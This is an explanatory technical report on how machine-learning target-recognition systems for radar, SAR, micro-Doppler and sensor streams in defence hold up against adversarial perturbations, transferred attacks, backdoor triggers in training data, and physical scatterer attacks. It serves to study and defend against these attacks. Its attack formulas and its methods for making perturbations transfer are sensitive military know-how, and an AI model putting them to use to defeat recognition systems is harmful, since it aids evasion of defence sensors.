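# Robustness of AI for radar and time-series sensor data in defence

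## How radar and time-series data differ from photographs

Military machine-learning systems use many kinds of data besides photographs, including radar images of the ground, radar echoes from aircraft and drones, radio signals, underwater sound, and readings from sensors on engines and gearboxes. A common task is automatic target recognition (ATR), in which software identifies the object in a sensor recording, such as the type of vehicle in a radar image. Such a system is robust if its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter, whether an opponent or the weather caused the change.

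Most of what researchers know about AI robustness comes from work on photographs. About a decade ago, they found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and they built the standard attacks, defences and tests around that finding. Radar and sensor recordings differ from photographs in what each number represents and how those numbers vary between recordings. Few people can tell by looking at a recording that something is wrong with it.

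### From a pulse to I/Q samples

A radar transmits a short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and records the echoes. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, which is about 300 million metres per second. An object at distance r, which radar engineers call its "range", therefore returns an echo after a delay of 2r/c. For a vehicle 10 km away, the delay is about 67 microseconds.

Two objects at slightly different ranges return echoes at slightly different times, and the radar can separate them only if the echoes do not run together. For a plain pulse of duration τ, Meyer (2025), in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*, gives the smallest separable distance as cτ/2. A resolution of 0.3 m would therefore need a pulse of two billionths of a second, too short to carry much energy. Many radars get round this with a chirp, a longer pulse whose frequency sweeps across a band of width B. The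 receiver compares the echo with a copy of the sweep, which compresses each long echo into a peak about 1/B wide. The range resolution then depends on the bandwidth alone:

ΔR = c / (2B)

A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a resolution of 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 5 × 10⁸) = 0.3 m. A bandwidth of 12.5 MHz gives 12 m, the resolution of a drone-detection radar that Gong, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition*. A tank seven metres long spans more than twenty cells of 0.3 m, but a small drone fits inside a single cell of 12 m, so software has to recognise it by something other than its shape.

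A radar echo arrives as a wave that oscillates billions of times a second, about ten billion in the X band, a range of frequencies common in military radar. The receiver removes this carrier oscillation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of attacks on radar images, describes the usual method, which is to multiply the signal by a reference wave at the carrier frequency and then filter out whatever still oscillates fast. The receiver repeats this with a copy of the reference wave a quarter of a cycle behind, which gives two numbers for each instant, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), together called an I/Q sample. Written as a complex number, I + jQ, the sample has a magnitude, √(I² + Q²), which is the amplitude of the echo, and an angle, which is its phase, the point in its cycle that the wave had reached on arrival.

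Phase has no counterpart in an ordinary photograph, and it is extremely sensitive to distance. A radar signal travels to the reflector and back, so the echo's phase depends on 4πr/λ, where r is the range and λ is the wavelength. In the X band, λ is about 3 cm, so moving a reflector 1.5 cm away from the radar changes the phase by a full cycle. When an object approaches at a steady speed v, the phase changes steadily from pulse to pulse, which is equivalent to a frequency shift of 2v/λ, known as the Doppler shift. For an X-band radar and an object approaching at 15 metres per second, the shift is about 1,000 Hz.

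Signal processing can turn these complex samples into a range profile, a SAR image or a micro-Doppler spectrogram before a classifier receives them.

### Range profiles

A high-resolution range profile is a one-dimensional plot of echo strength against range. Processors measure the echo at a series of frequencies across the band, then use an inverse Fourier transform to convert those measurements into echo strength at successive ranges (*Large Language Models Can Achieve Explainable and Training-Free One-shot HRRP ATR*, 2025). Each value in the profile sums the echoes from every part of the object inside one range cell. A ship appears as a row of peaks produced by scattering centres, which are points on an object that return a strong echo. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) explains that long-range radars often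 use profiles because two-dimensional maps would take too much computing at their scan rates.

The profile depends heavily on the aspect angle, the angle between the object's heading and the direction of the radar beam. Part of this dependence is simple projection, since a ship end-on to the radar fills many more range cells than the same ship side-on. The finer changes come from phase. If two scattering centres are in the same range cell, one metre apart across the line of sight, turning the object by one degree changes the difference between their distances to the radar by 1.7 cm. That is more than half the X-band wavelength, enough to take their combined echo from reinforcement through cancellation and back. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) illustrates this variability with three profiles of one ship at nearby aspect angles.

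Different objects can also produce similar profiles, since projection onto a line discards most of their shape. To test how much a classifier loses without the viewing angle, Brient and colleagues supplied the angle along with the profile for two collections of measured ship profiles and for profiles derived from MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten vehicle types. Accuracy rose by about 7% on average. In operation the ship's heading isn't supplied, so they also estimated the angle from the ship's track. With estimated angles, the classifier kept part of the gain for single profiles and nearly all of it for sequences of profiles.

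### SAR images

A radar's bandwidth determines how well it can separate objects at different distances. To separate objects side by side at the same distance, it needs a narrow beam, which requires a long antenna. NASA gives the example of a satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5 cm, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to achieve a resolution of 10 m.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids this by recording the echoes from many pulses as the radar moves along a flight path and an object lies in its beam. A computer combines the echoes, including their phases, into a detailed image of the ground, as if one very long antenna had collected them all. The idea goes back to Carl Wiley, an engineer at Goodyear Aircraft, who noticed in 1952 that the Doppler shift of an object's echo corresponds to its position along the track. Meyer puts the resolution of modern satellite systems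 between about 0.5 and 20 m, and airborne radars achieve finer resolution.

The result resembles a grainy black-and-white aerial photograph, but its axes are position along the flight path and distance from the radar. *Radar Fields* (2023) explains that reflectors at the same distance and the same position along the track land in the same pixel, where their responses add. The top of a tower is nearer to an aircraft than its foot, so in the image the tower leans towards the radar, an effect called layover. Ground behind the tower receives no pulse and stays dark. This radar shadow always falls on the far side of the object and carries a good deal of information about its shape. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which shadows alone gave 77.0% accuracy on MSTAR's ten vehicle types.

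Developers often rotate training photographs to get more of them. This does not work for SAR images, because layover and shadow have fixed directions. *Deep Learning Meets SAR* (Zhu, Montazeri and colleagues, 2020) points out that rotating a SAR image creates a picture no radar would produce.

The grain in a SAR image is speckle. One 10 m cell of meadow contains thousands of small reflectors, all at slightly different distances and so with different phases. Their echoes reinforce each other in one cell and largely cancel in the next, although the grass is the same. Over uniform ground with average brightness σ₀, Meyer gives the distribution of a pixel's intensity I as

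p(I) = (1/σ₀) exp(−I/σ₀)

In this distribution the standard deviation equals the mean. About one pixel in ten has less than a tenth of the average brightness, and about one in seven has more than twice the average. Speckle multiplies the true brightness, so bright areas fluctuate more than dark ones, whereas noise in a photograph is often modelled as a small random amount added to each pixel.

SAR images also cover a very wide range of values. Zhu and colleagues put it at up to 90 decibels for one satellite, a power ratio of a billion to one, with most pixels dim and a few extremely bright. Developers usually compress this range before training, often by taking the logarithm, which also turns the multiplicative speckle into an additive disturbance. After a logarithm, equal steps in pixel value represent equal ratios of echo strength, so raising a bright pixel by one step takes much more extra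 energy than raising a dim one. Most classifiers also receive only magnitudes, though Zhu and colleagues consider phase the most valuable part of SAR data.

An object's SAR image changes with viewing angle for the same reasons as its range profile. Engineers describe the view by azimuth, the compass direction from which the radar views the object, and depression angle, how steeply the radar points down. Flat metal plates reflect radar somewhat like mirrors, so a small turn may make one bright point vanish and another appear elsewhere on a vehicle's hull. The side facing away from the radar returns little signal. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists the dependence of SAR images on azimuth, incidence angle, radar frequency and resolution among the main obstacles to applying ordinary image classifiers.

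### Micro-Doppler spectrograms

Each moving part of an object adds its own Doppler shift, and the pattern of these shifts is the object's micro-Doppler signature. The tip of a drone blade 12 cm long that turns 100 times a second moves at about 75 metres per second, towards the radar for half of each turn and away for the other half. In the X band, its echo therefore swings by up to 5,000 Hz either side of the echo from the drone's body. A bird's wings beat far more slowly, and *Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (2025) reports that radar can tell rotor drones from birds by this difference. Thirteen of the seventeen commercial drone-detection radars that Gong and colleagues list use micro-Doppler for identification.

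The usual input to a classifier is a spectrogram. Software makes one with the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the stream of I/Q samples into short overlapping windows, computes the frequencies in each and sets the results side by side. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the result as a map with time on one axis and Doppler frequency, which corresponds to velocity, on the other. How much the map shows depends on how long the radar stays on the target. Gong and colleagues compared radars with similar frequency and velocity resolution. A radar that stayed on a four-rotor drone for 2.7 milliseconds picked up almost no micro-Doppler, while one that stayed on it for 89 milliseconds picked up a weak signal, a tenth as strong as the echo from the drone's body.

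Spectrograms look like pictures, and developers feed them to networks designed for pictures. An object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears in the frame, but shifting a pattern along a spectrogram's velocity axis changes the speed of the motion it represents. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) shifted a recording of a person picking up an object along that axis. Two different networks then labelled it "walking" with high confidence, although the pattern's shape had not changed. A person on a treadmill walks with no net velocity, so whether the label is an error depends on whether speed is part of the definition of walking.

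A further step gives the cadence-velocity diagram, which shows how often each velocity recurs. *Attention-based Dual-stream Vision Transformer for Radar Gait Recognition* (2021) defines it as the Fourier transform of the spectrogram along the time axis. Its rows correspond to velocities and its columns to repetition rates, so a walker's swinging leg shows up at the rate of the stride. Czerkawski and colleagues keep only the magnitude of this transform, which discards information about when each movement happened, so a recording that starts a few milliseconds late gives nearly the same diagram.

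### Radio signals and other sensor streams

I/Q samples can also describe intercepted radio transmissions. A transmitter encodes information by varying the wave. In binary phase-shift keying, for instance, the phase jumps between two values half a cycle apart, and other schemes also vary the amplitude. Modulation classification means recognising the scheme from the received samples alone, which helps a military listener work out who is transmitting. The signal's path and the radio equipment cause natural variation in these samples. Echoes from buildings overlap with the direct signal, and a slight mismatch between the two radios' clocks makes the phase drift from sample to sample. Noise may also be much stronger than the signal. Its relative level is given by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal,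 and at −20 dB the noise is a hundred times stronger.

Sonar works much like radar, but uses sound in water instead of radio waves in air. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Passive sonar only records, usually with many underwater microphones, and a classifier detects the rhythm of a propeller or the hum of a pump. Vibration monitoring uses accelerometers bolted to machinery such as a helicopter gearbox, where a damaged gear tooth adds a faint knock on every revolution. Engine monitoring combines temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds and fuel flow to warn of a fault or estimate remaining working life.

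In all these streams, the order of the values matters, and shuffling them would destroy the information. The streams usually have several channels that are physically linked. For example, if fuel flow rises and exhaust temperature does not, either the engine has changed or a sensor is wrong. Sampling rates also vary. An accelerometer may take tens of thousands of readings a second while an oil thermometer takes one, and software has to align the two before a model can use them. The same event can also run faster or slower on different occasions. Dynamic time warping allows for this by letting either sequence stretch locally in time when the two are compared.

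### Attacks, adversarial training and distribution shift

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget is the maximum size of that change under a stated measure. A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, while a physical attack changes the scene or the transmitted signal so that the sensor records the change.

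The simplest standard method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014. Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. FGSM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to *raise* the loss. For an input x with correct label y, it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, moving every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. An input of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values, so many negligible effects on the loss add up to a large one.

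Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It moves the input by a smaller amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and moves again, and after each move it pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back within the limit:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y))), with each value kept within ε of x

Czerkawski and colleagues attacked their two micro-Doppler networks, which had learned to recognise six human activities from spectrograms, with twenty such steps. The networks scored 86% and 89% on unaltered test recordings. Both scored zero under PGD, which could change each input value by at most 0.1.

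That was a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must rely on the model's outputs or guesswork. One common method is a transferred attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to compute a perturbation, and applies that perturbation to the target. When Czerkawski and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and tried them on the other, accuracy fell to about 40%. This is far less damage than the white-box attack did, even though both networks were trained on the same recordings, which a real opponent would rarely have.

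White-box access is still the usual assumption in radar research. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tabulates fourteen studies of attacks on SAR images. Nine cover only white-box attacks, and thirteen use the MSTAR dataset.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. The developer perturbs training examples with an attack such as PGD and trains the model on them with the correct labels. In the micro-Doppler experiment, this raised accuracy under attack from zero to 20% for one network and 40% for the other. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed data, from 86% to 79% and from 89% to 84%.

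Even without an attacker, a model can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. The cause might be a steeper depression angle, wet ground, a different radio receiver or a newly overhauled engine. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which someone finds by searching for a worst case, a distribution shift arises from operating conditions, and it is often much larger.

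### The usual data sets

MSTAR is the usual test dataset for SAR recognition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA collected its X-band images from an aircraft, at a resolution of 0.3 m. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 14,557 images in the set and reports that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on it. In the standard test, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and classifies 3,203 taken at 15°. The images cover almost every degree of azimuth and, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), include three variants each of the BMP2 and the T72. Modern networks score about 99%, helped by backgrounds that partly reveal the vehicle type.

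For modulation classification, most researchers use the RadioML datasets from the company DeepSig. RadioML 2016.10A contains 220,000 signals of 128 samples each, covering 11 modulation types and SNRs from −20 to +18 dB, according to *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026). *HFEMCNet* (2026) reports that the dataset's makers generated the signals in software and used Shakespeare's text as the message for the digital types.

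RadioML 2018.01A is larger, with more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 samples each, 24 modulation types and SNRs up to +30 dB. DeepSig describes it as a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings, but *CorteXforge* (2026) calls it synthetic and offers nearly three million new over-the-air recordings of the same 24 types. DeepSig now provides its old datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to record their own real data.

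### The data types side by side

Limits on perturbation size are intuitive for photographs because a person can look at the picture and confirm that nothing important has changed. Lemeire and colleagues argue that these limits matter less for SAR because people find the images hard to read, so the user probably depends on software already and an attacker has less need to be subtle. Raw I/Q samples are even harder to judge by eye.

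| Data | What one value means | Natural variation | Can a person check it by eye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Brightness of one colour at one point in the view | Lighting, weather, viewpoint, blur | Yes, without training |
| SAR image | Summed echo from all reflectors in one cell of range and along-track position | Speckle; bright points that come and go with viewing angle; layover and shadow | Partly, with training |
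| I/Q samples | Amplitude and phase of a radio wave at one instant | Noise, overlapping echoes, frequency and timing offsets | Not in raw form; a specialist can judge some features from plots |
| Sensor streams | One physical quantity, such as pressure or acceleration, on one channel at one time | Load, wear, sensor drift, events that run faster or slower | Large faults on a plot; small changes rarely |

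## The case that methods for photographs carry over

A trained classifier is a mathematical function that converts an array of numbers into a score for each possible label. Its calculations are the same whether a camera or a radar produced the numbers. FGSM and PGD need only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and software can compute that gradient for a SAR image or a range profile as it does for a photograph. If that is all that matters, radar classifiers should share the weaknesses of photograph classifiers, and the attacks, defences and test software built for photographs should work on radar data with little change.

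SAR researchers have mostly assumed that methods for photographs carry over to radar. They usually treat a radar image as a grayscale picture and train a network designed for photographs on it. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, call SAR recognition a subfield of computer vision and note that these borrowed networks outperformed older methods, including those based on scattering centres. Ten of the eleven target classifiers in their experiments were borrowed designs. When the network, training method and input format all come from work on photographs, a radar classifier probably has the same weaknesses as a photograph classifier.

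### Attacks on SAR images

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*. They trained five networks on the standard MSTAR split, and again on satellite radar images of three kinds of merchant ship from the OpenSARShip dataset. Most of their attack code came from CleverHans and Foolbox, two software libraries that researchers use mainly on photograph classifiers. The perturbation budget was 1/255, so no pixel could change by more than one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, whereas work on photographs commonly allows eight steps.

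The table gives accuracy before and after a white-box PGD attack of 50 steps, in per cent.

| Network | MSTAR, unaltered | MSTAR, attacked | Ships, unaltered | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 98.9 | 26.3 | 83.3 | 52.9 |
| VGG11 | 98.3 | 7.3 | 79.6 | 31.0 |
| VGG16 | 99.0 | 8.6 | 79.2 | 22.4 |
| ResNet18 | 99.1 | 6.8 | 81.0 | 12.1 |
| ResNet101 | 97.1 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 11.2 |

Most of these networks did worse under attack than random guessing, which would give 10% accuracy on the ten MSTAR vehicles and 33% on the three ship types. Adversarial training, also borrowed from work on photographs, raised ResNet18's accuracy on MSTAR under the same attack to 86%.

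Robustness also differed between networks. AConvNet, the only one of the five designed for SAR, has less than 2% as many adjustable weights as ResNet101. It was nearly the most robust network on MSTAR and clearly the most robust on ships. Chen and colleagues credit its large convolution kernels (the filters a network slides across an image), which they think capture scattering patterns better. ResNet101 was the most robust on MSTAR but the least robust on ships, so a ranking from one radar dataset may not hold on another.

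Chen and colleagues computed how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. Ordinarily trained networks often depended on the background or the shadow, while adversarially trained ones depended more on the target. Because MSTAR's backgrounds partly reveal the vehicle type, some of the brittleness on that dataset may come from how its images were collected rather than from radar imagery in general.

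Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, looked for the point at which a perturbation does the most damage without becoming detectable. They divided MSTAR into separate sets of images for the attacker and the victim, and computed perturbations on several surrogate networks together. The strongest attack reduced the target networks' average accuracy to 8.96%.

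Su and colleagues then used a search algorithm to find a set of perturbations with the best trade-offs between lowering the target's accuracy and staying hard to see. They measured visibility with LPIPS, which uses networks trained on photographs to score how different two pictures look. They ran YOLOv10, a standard object detector, on the images in this set to find the critical point at which the perturbation is detected. There the perturbation factor was 0.031, or about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the target's accuracy was 28.81%. With Faster R-CNN, an older detector, they could raise the factor to 0.045, and accuracy fell to 12.37%. The damage an attacker can do unnoticed therefore depends partly on the software the defender uses to check incoming images.

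An attack can also move pixels instead of adding values to them. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) place nine control points on a SAR image and shift them, which stretches the image. The gradient gives the direction of each shift. The central point, over the vehicle, can move only a little, but the eight outer points can move further because the team found that networks rely heavily on the background and changes there are harder to see.

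Eight networks, including recent transformer designs, had accuracies between 96.2% and 99.7% on unaltered MSTAR images. With white-box access, warping caused errors on 78.6% of the images that the networks had classified correctly, compared with 73.0% for PGD. The gap was wider against a ResNet with adversarial training, where warping caused errors on 63% and PGD on 48%. The same happens with photographs, where training against added noise gives less protection against other kinds of change.

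Zhang and colleagues argue that effective perturbations tend to be more visible in SAR images than in photographs, because the way objects scatter radar waves makes the information in SAR images sparse. Their image-quality scores fit this claim. On SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical pictures, images attacked with PGD scored 0.51 and warped images 0.57. However, SSIM compares local patterns, and in dark, nearly uniform clutter even a faint change alters much of the pattern, so a low score does not prove that an analyst would notice the change.

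The study by Chen and colleagues complicates the argument further. Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack fooled their ResNet on 79% of images with a typical change of about 7/255 per pixel, as implied by their noise figures. Chen and colleagues did more damage to ResNet18 with a limit of 1/255. The two teams split MSTAR and trained their networks differently, and such choices may affect how large a perturbation must be as much as the sparsity of the images does.

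### Attacks on range profiles

Range profiles are a harder test of whether methods for photographs carry over, because FGSM relies on many small effects adding up and a one-dimensional profile usually has far fewer values than an image. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) attacked a small convolutional network that identifies three types of air target. They used 6,000 measured profiles and tested FGSM, PGD and a transferred black-box attack. They judged that the network needed protection.

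Their defence also came from work on photographs. It combined a fast form of adversarial training with a network that removes noise from the input and a final check for anomalies. This reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered profiles by 2.1 percentage points and increased processing time by less than 20%. These results, together with the micro-Doppler networks whose accuracy Czerkawski and colleagues reduced to zero, suggest that the weakness extends to radar data that do not look like pictures.

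### When the attacker lacks the model and the data

In defence, an attacker rarely has white-box access, since a military keeps both its classifiers and their training images secret. Transferred attacks remove part of this difficulty, but researchers usually train the attacker's surrogate network and the victim's network on the same collection of images. Even Su and colleagues, who trained the two networks on separate images, took both sets from MSTAR.

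Peng and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker has only simulated radar images. They reason that an army knows the shape of its own vehicles and can estimate an opponent's radar frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and intercepted signals. It can then simulate how its vehicles would appear on the opponent's radar, train a surrogate on the simulations, and compute perturbations from them.

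The experiment used SAMPLE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs 1,345 measured SAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles in the same positions. The team trained eleven target networks on the measured images, each reaching at least 99.8% accuracy, and a ResNet18 surrogate on the simulated images. They computed each perturbation on a simulated image, using a budget of 16/255, and added it to the matching measured image.

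With PGD, the target networks misclassified 25% of the images on average, compared with 52% when the surrogate had trained on measured images. Other attacks lost a similar share of their effect, with the most successful one falling from 80% to 40%. Random noise within the same budget caused errors on less than 0.2% of images, so the targets failed because of the perturbation's pattern and not simply because the images were noisier.

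The researchers then improved the surrogate without using any measured images. A perturbation transfers well if the surrogate's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the target's, but an attacker without the target cannot compare the two. Peng and colleagues therefore used a substitute, the similarity between the surrogate's own gradients on a simulated image x and on the same image with random noise n added:

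S = cos(∇ₓ L(x + n), ∇ₓ L(x))

A value of S near 1 means the gradient barely changes when the image does. Training the surrogate to increase S, and then adjusting its architecture using a related measure, raised PGD's success rate from 25% to 47%, nearly as high as with the surrogate trained on measured images.

A surrogate's accuracy at recognising vehicles poorly predicted how well the attacks made with it worked. The original surrogate, trained only on simulated data, identified 66% of the measured images. Adding noise to its training data raised this to 91% but lowered attack success to 18%. The version that produced the best attacks identified only 47%. A defender therefore cannot judge the threat from simulated data by measuring the accuracy of a classifier trained on them.

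Two features of the experiment limit how far the figures apply. The main tests favour the attacker by assuming they have a simulation matching each measured image, including the vehicle's position relative to the radar. When the two sides trained on different random subsets of the data, attacks transferred less well. The team also trained the target networks on all the available measured images and then attacked those same images, whereas a system in use receives new ones.

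Later work has improved transfer further. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) adds a stage of training on a specially generated dataset and reports better transfer from simulated to measured images than earlier methods. *MAS-PD* describes an attack computed on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. On MSTAR, its average success rate was 68.82% against other transformers and 67.14% against convolutional networks, while the older attacks tested stayed below 50% and 40% respectively.

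The location of a perturbation within the image also affects how well it transfers between networks. *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* (2025) used one surrogate and seven target networks on MSTAR to compare perturbations confined to different parts of the image. Perturbations limited to the vehicle's pixels transferred poorly, and extending them to the radar shadow made them more effective.

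### Tampering with training data

An attacker who can reach the training data has another option. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The finished network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the chosen label when the trigger is present. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, write the attacker's aim as finding network weights that minimise

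E[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E[L(f(x ⊕ T), y*)]

The first term is the average loss on clean images x with correct labels y. The second is the average loss on images that carry the trigger T, measured against the attacker's label y*. The factor λ sets the weight of the second term. Nothing in the formula is specific to radar, and the technique came from work on photographs and similar images.

*CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied a backdoor attack to SAR classifiers. It started with triggers made of random pixel noise and improved them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The algorithm searched for triggers that succeeded often and changed the image little, and it had to keep accuracy on clean images close to that of an untampered network. On six types of network, tested with MSTAR and a set of ship images, the triggers succeeded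 more often and changed the images less than those of five existing backdoor attacks. *DACO-BD* defends against such attacks by searching for a combination of alterations to the training images that weakens the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

Hou and colleagues consider federated learning, in which several sites train a shared network without pooling their images. Each site sends a central server only the changes that its own training makes to the network's weights. This keeps the images private, but the server cannot inspect them, and one compromised site can introduce a backdoor into the shared network.

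Here the defences from photographs carry over less well than the attack. Some of them look for sites whose updates differ from the rest. Hou and colleagues say these defences often reject honest sites, because speckle makes honest updates vary too. Others assume additive noise, which does not fit speckle. Speckle can also hide a trigger. Their own defence models speckle with a gamma distribution, which includes speckle's exponential distribution as a special case. On MSTAR and OpenSARShip, it kept higher accuracy on clean images than existing federated defences did and let fewer backdoor attacks succeed.

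To use a backdoor, an attacker has to tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into an image that the system receives. If the trigger is a pattern of pixel noise, the second step raises the same difficulty as delivering any other perturbation.

### Whether anyone could cause such edits

The evidence that these networks are brittle to edited data is strong. Three of the studies above together tested two dozen classifiers, from small SAR-specific networks to large transformers, and every classifier made many more errors after small, well-chosen changes to the data. Software made for photographs worked on radar images, and so did the basic attacks.

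However, all of these main experiments used digital attacks, which require access to the system that carries or stores the data. Without that access, an opponent would need a physical attack that made the radar itself produce the edited array.

A digital attack on a photograph can be made physical by printing the altered image. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on paper and found that they could still fool a classifier. Printing has no equivalent for SAR, because a computer assembles each pixel from echoes collected along the whole flight path. Zhang and colleagues write that carrying out their warping physically "remains challenging", and suggest deceptive jamming, the transmission of false echoes, as a possible method. Chen and colleagues list the lack of physical information in digital perturbations among the limits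 of their adversarial training.

Changing shadow pixels in a radar image makes a perturbation transfer better, but shadowed ground returns almost no echo. Brightening those pixels would require an additional signal that the radar's processing places in the shadow.

Pixel budgets are also a poor measure of what an opponent could do. If a developer maps an image that covers 60 decibels onto 255 logarithmic steps, each step is about a quarter of a decibel, a change of roughly 6% in echo power, whether the pixel is bright or dim. On a linear brightness scale, one step is negligible for the brightest pixel but may exceed the value of a dim one. Two tests with the same budget of 1/255 can therefore allow very different changes to the radar signal.

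Peng and colleagues accept that "there is no point in researching the transfer risks" if an opponent could not physically inject perturbations into a SAR system, but they believe that existing jamming tools could reproduce digital perturbations. Their improved surrogate raised the average success rate of an attack limited to three added scattering centres from 26% to 35%, although they tested this by editing images as well.

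Digital tests are still useful to a developer because they take little effort to run and expose weaknesses quickly. A network that withstands every edit within a budget also withstands every physical change within that budget, but real changes often exceed it. A metal reflector beside a vehicle can turn a few dark pixels into some of the brightest in the image, a change far larger than 1/255. A good score in a digital test therefore gives little assurance that the network would withstand what an opponent might do on the ground.

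## The case that an attack must obey the physics of the sensor

Some researchers hold that a perturbation matters only if a physical attack could produce it, for instance by attaching metal objects to a vehicle or transmitting a signal to the radar. They think developers should test defences against such changes rather than against arbitrary edits to pixels.

In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argued that an opponent would struggle to break into a SAR system and edit its images, because the system generates them internally. They considered it more practical to place false objects, or scatterers, near the target. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) went further and called added scatterers the only type of attack on SAR classifiers that anyone could so far carry out in practice.

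An attacker can change a radar image in fewer ways by physical means than by editing its pixels. Physical means cannot set thousands of pixels independently, because one reflector's echo spreads over neighbouring pixels in a pattern that depends on the radar's processing. But a single reflector can brighten those few pixels far beyond the limits usually placed on pixel edits. A network that withstands pixel edits may therefore fail against physical changes, and vice versa.

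### What a pixel budget allows

Suppose a developer stores echo amplitudes on a linear scale from 0 to 1 and tests a classifier with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Every pixel may rise by that amount. For a pixel with amplitude a, the change in decibels is

20 log₁₀((a + 8/255) / a)

| Original amplitude | Highest amplitude allowed | Change | Echo power multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 12.3 dB | 17 |
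| 0.1 | 0.131 | 2.4 dB | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.831 | 0.33 dB | 1.08 |

Under the budget, an attacker can multiply the echo from a patch of dark ground by 17 or erase it completely, but can strengthen a bright point on the vehicle by only 8% or weaken it by about 0.35 dB. Bright points on a real vehicle vary by much more than that when the vehicle turns slightly. The budget therefore excludes changes that happen all the time and permits large ones where an opponent may have no means of making them.

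A logarithmic scale removes part of the problem because eight steps then change every pixel by the same amount, about 1.9 dB if the scale covers 60 dB. But the attacker in such a test still chooses each pixel's change separately, which no object on the ground could do. Neither scale allows a change as large as a metal reflector can cause. A reflector that raises a pixel from 0.01 to 0.5 on the linear scale changes it by 34 dB, more than fifteen times the budget of 8/255.

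### The scattering-centre model

To search only among plausible changes, researchers need a formula that turns a description of an object into its radar image. Most use the attributed scattering centre model, which dates from 1999. It relies on the fact that when the wavelength is much smaller than the object, the total echo is close to the sum of the echoes from a limited number of scattering centres. Each centre contributes

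E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp(−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

where f is the radar frequency, f_c is the centre of the radar's band, and φ is the angle from which the radar views the scene at a given moment. The amplitude A sets the strength of the echo. The first exponential contains the centre's position, x and y, and gives the phase of the echo, which depends on distance in the way described earlier for a single reflector. The exponent α describes how the echo's strength varies with frequency, and it differs between shapes. It is 0 for a sphere and 1 for a corner where three plates meet. L and φ̄ are the length and orientation of an extended feature such as a straight edge, which reflects strongly only when the radar sees it broadside. For a small feature L is zero, and γ describes how its echo fades with angle.

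Software computes this sum at each of the radar's frequencies and viewing angles, then applies a two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform to get an image. A single point becomes a bright spot surrounded by faint sidelobes, as it would in a real SAR image.

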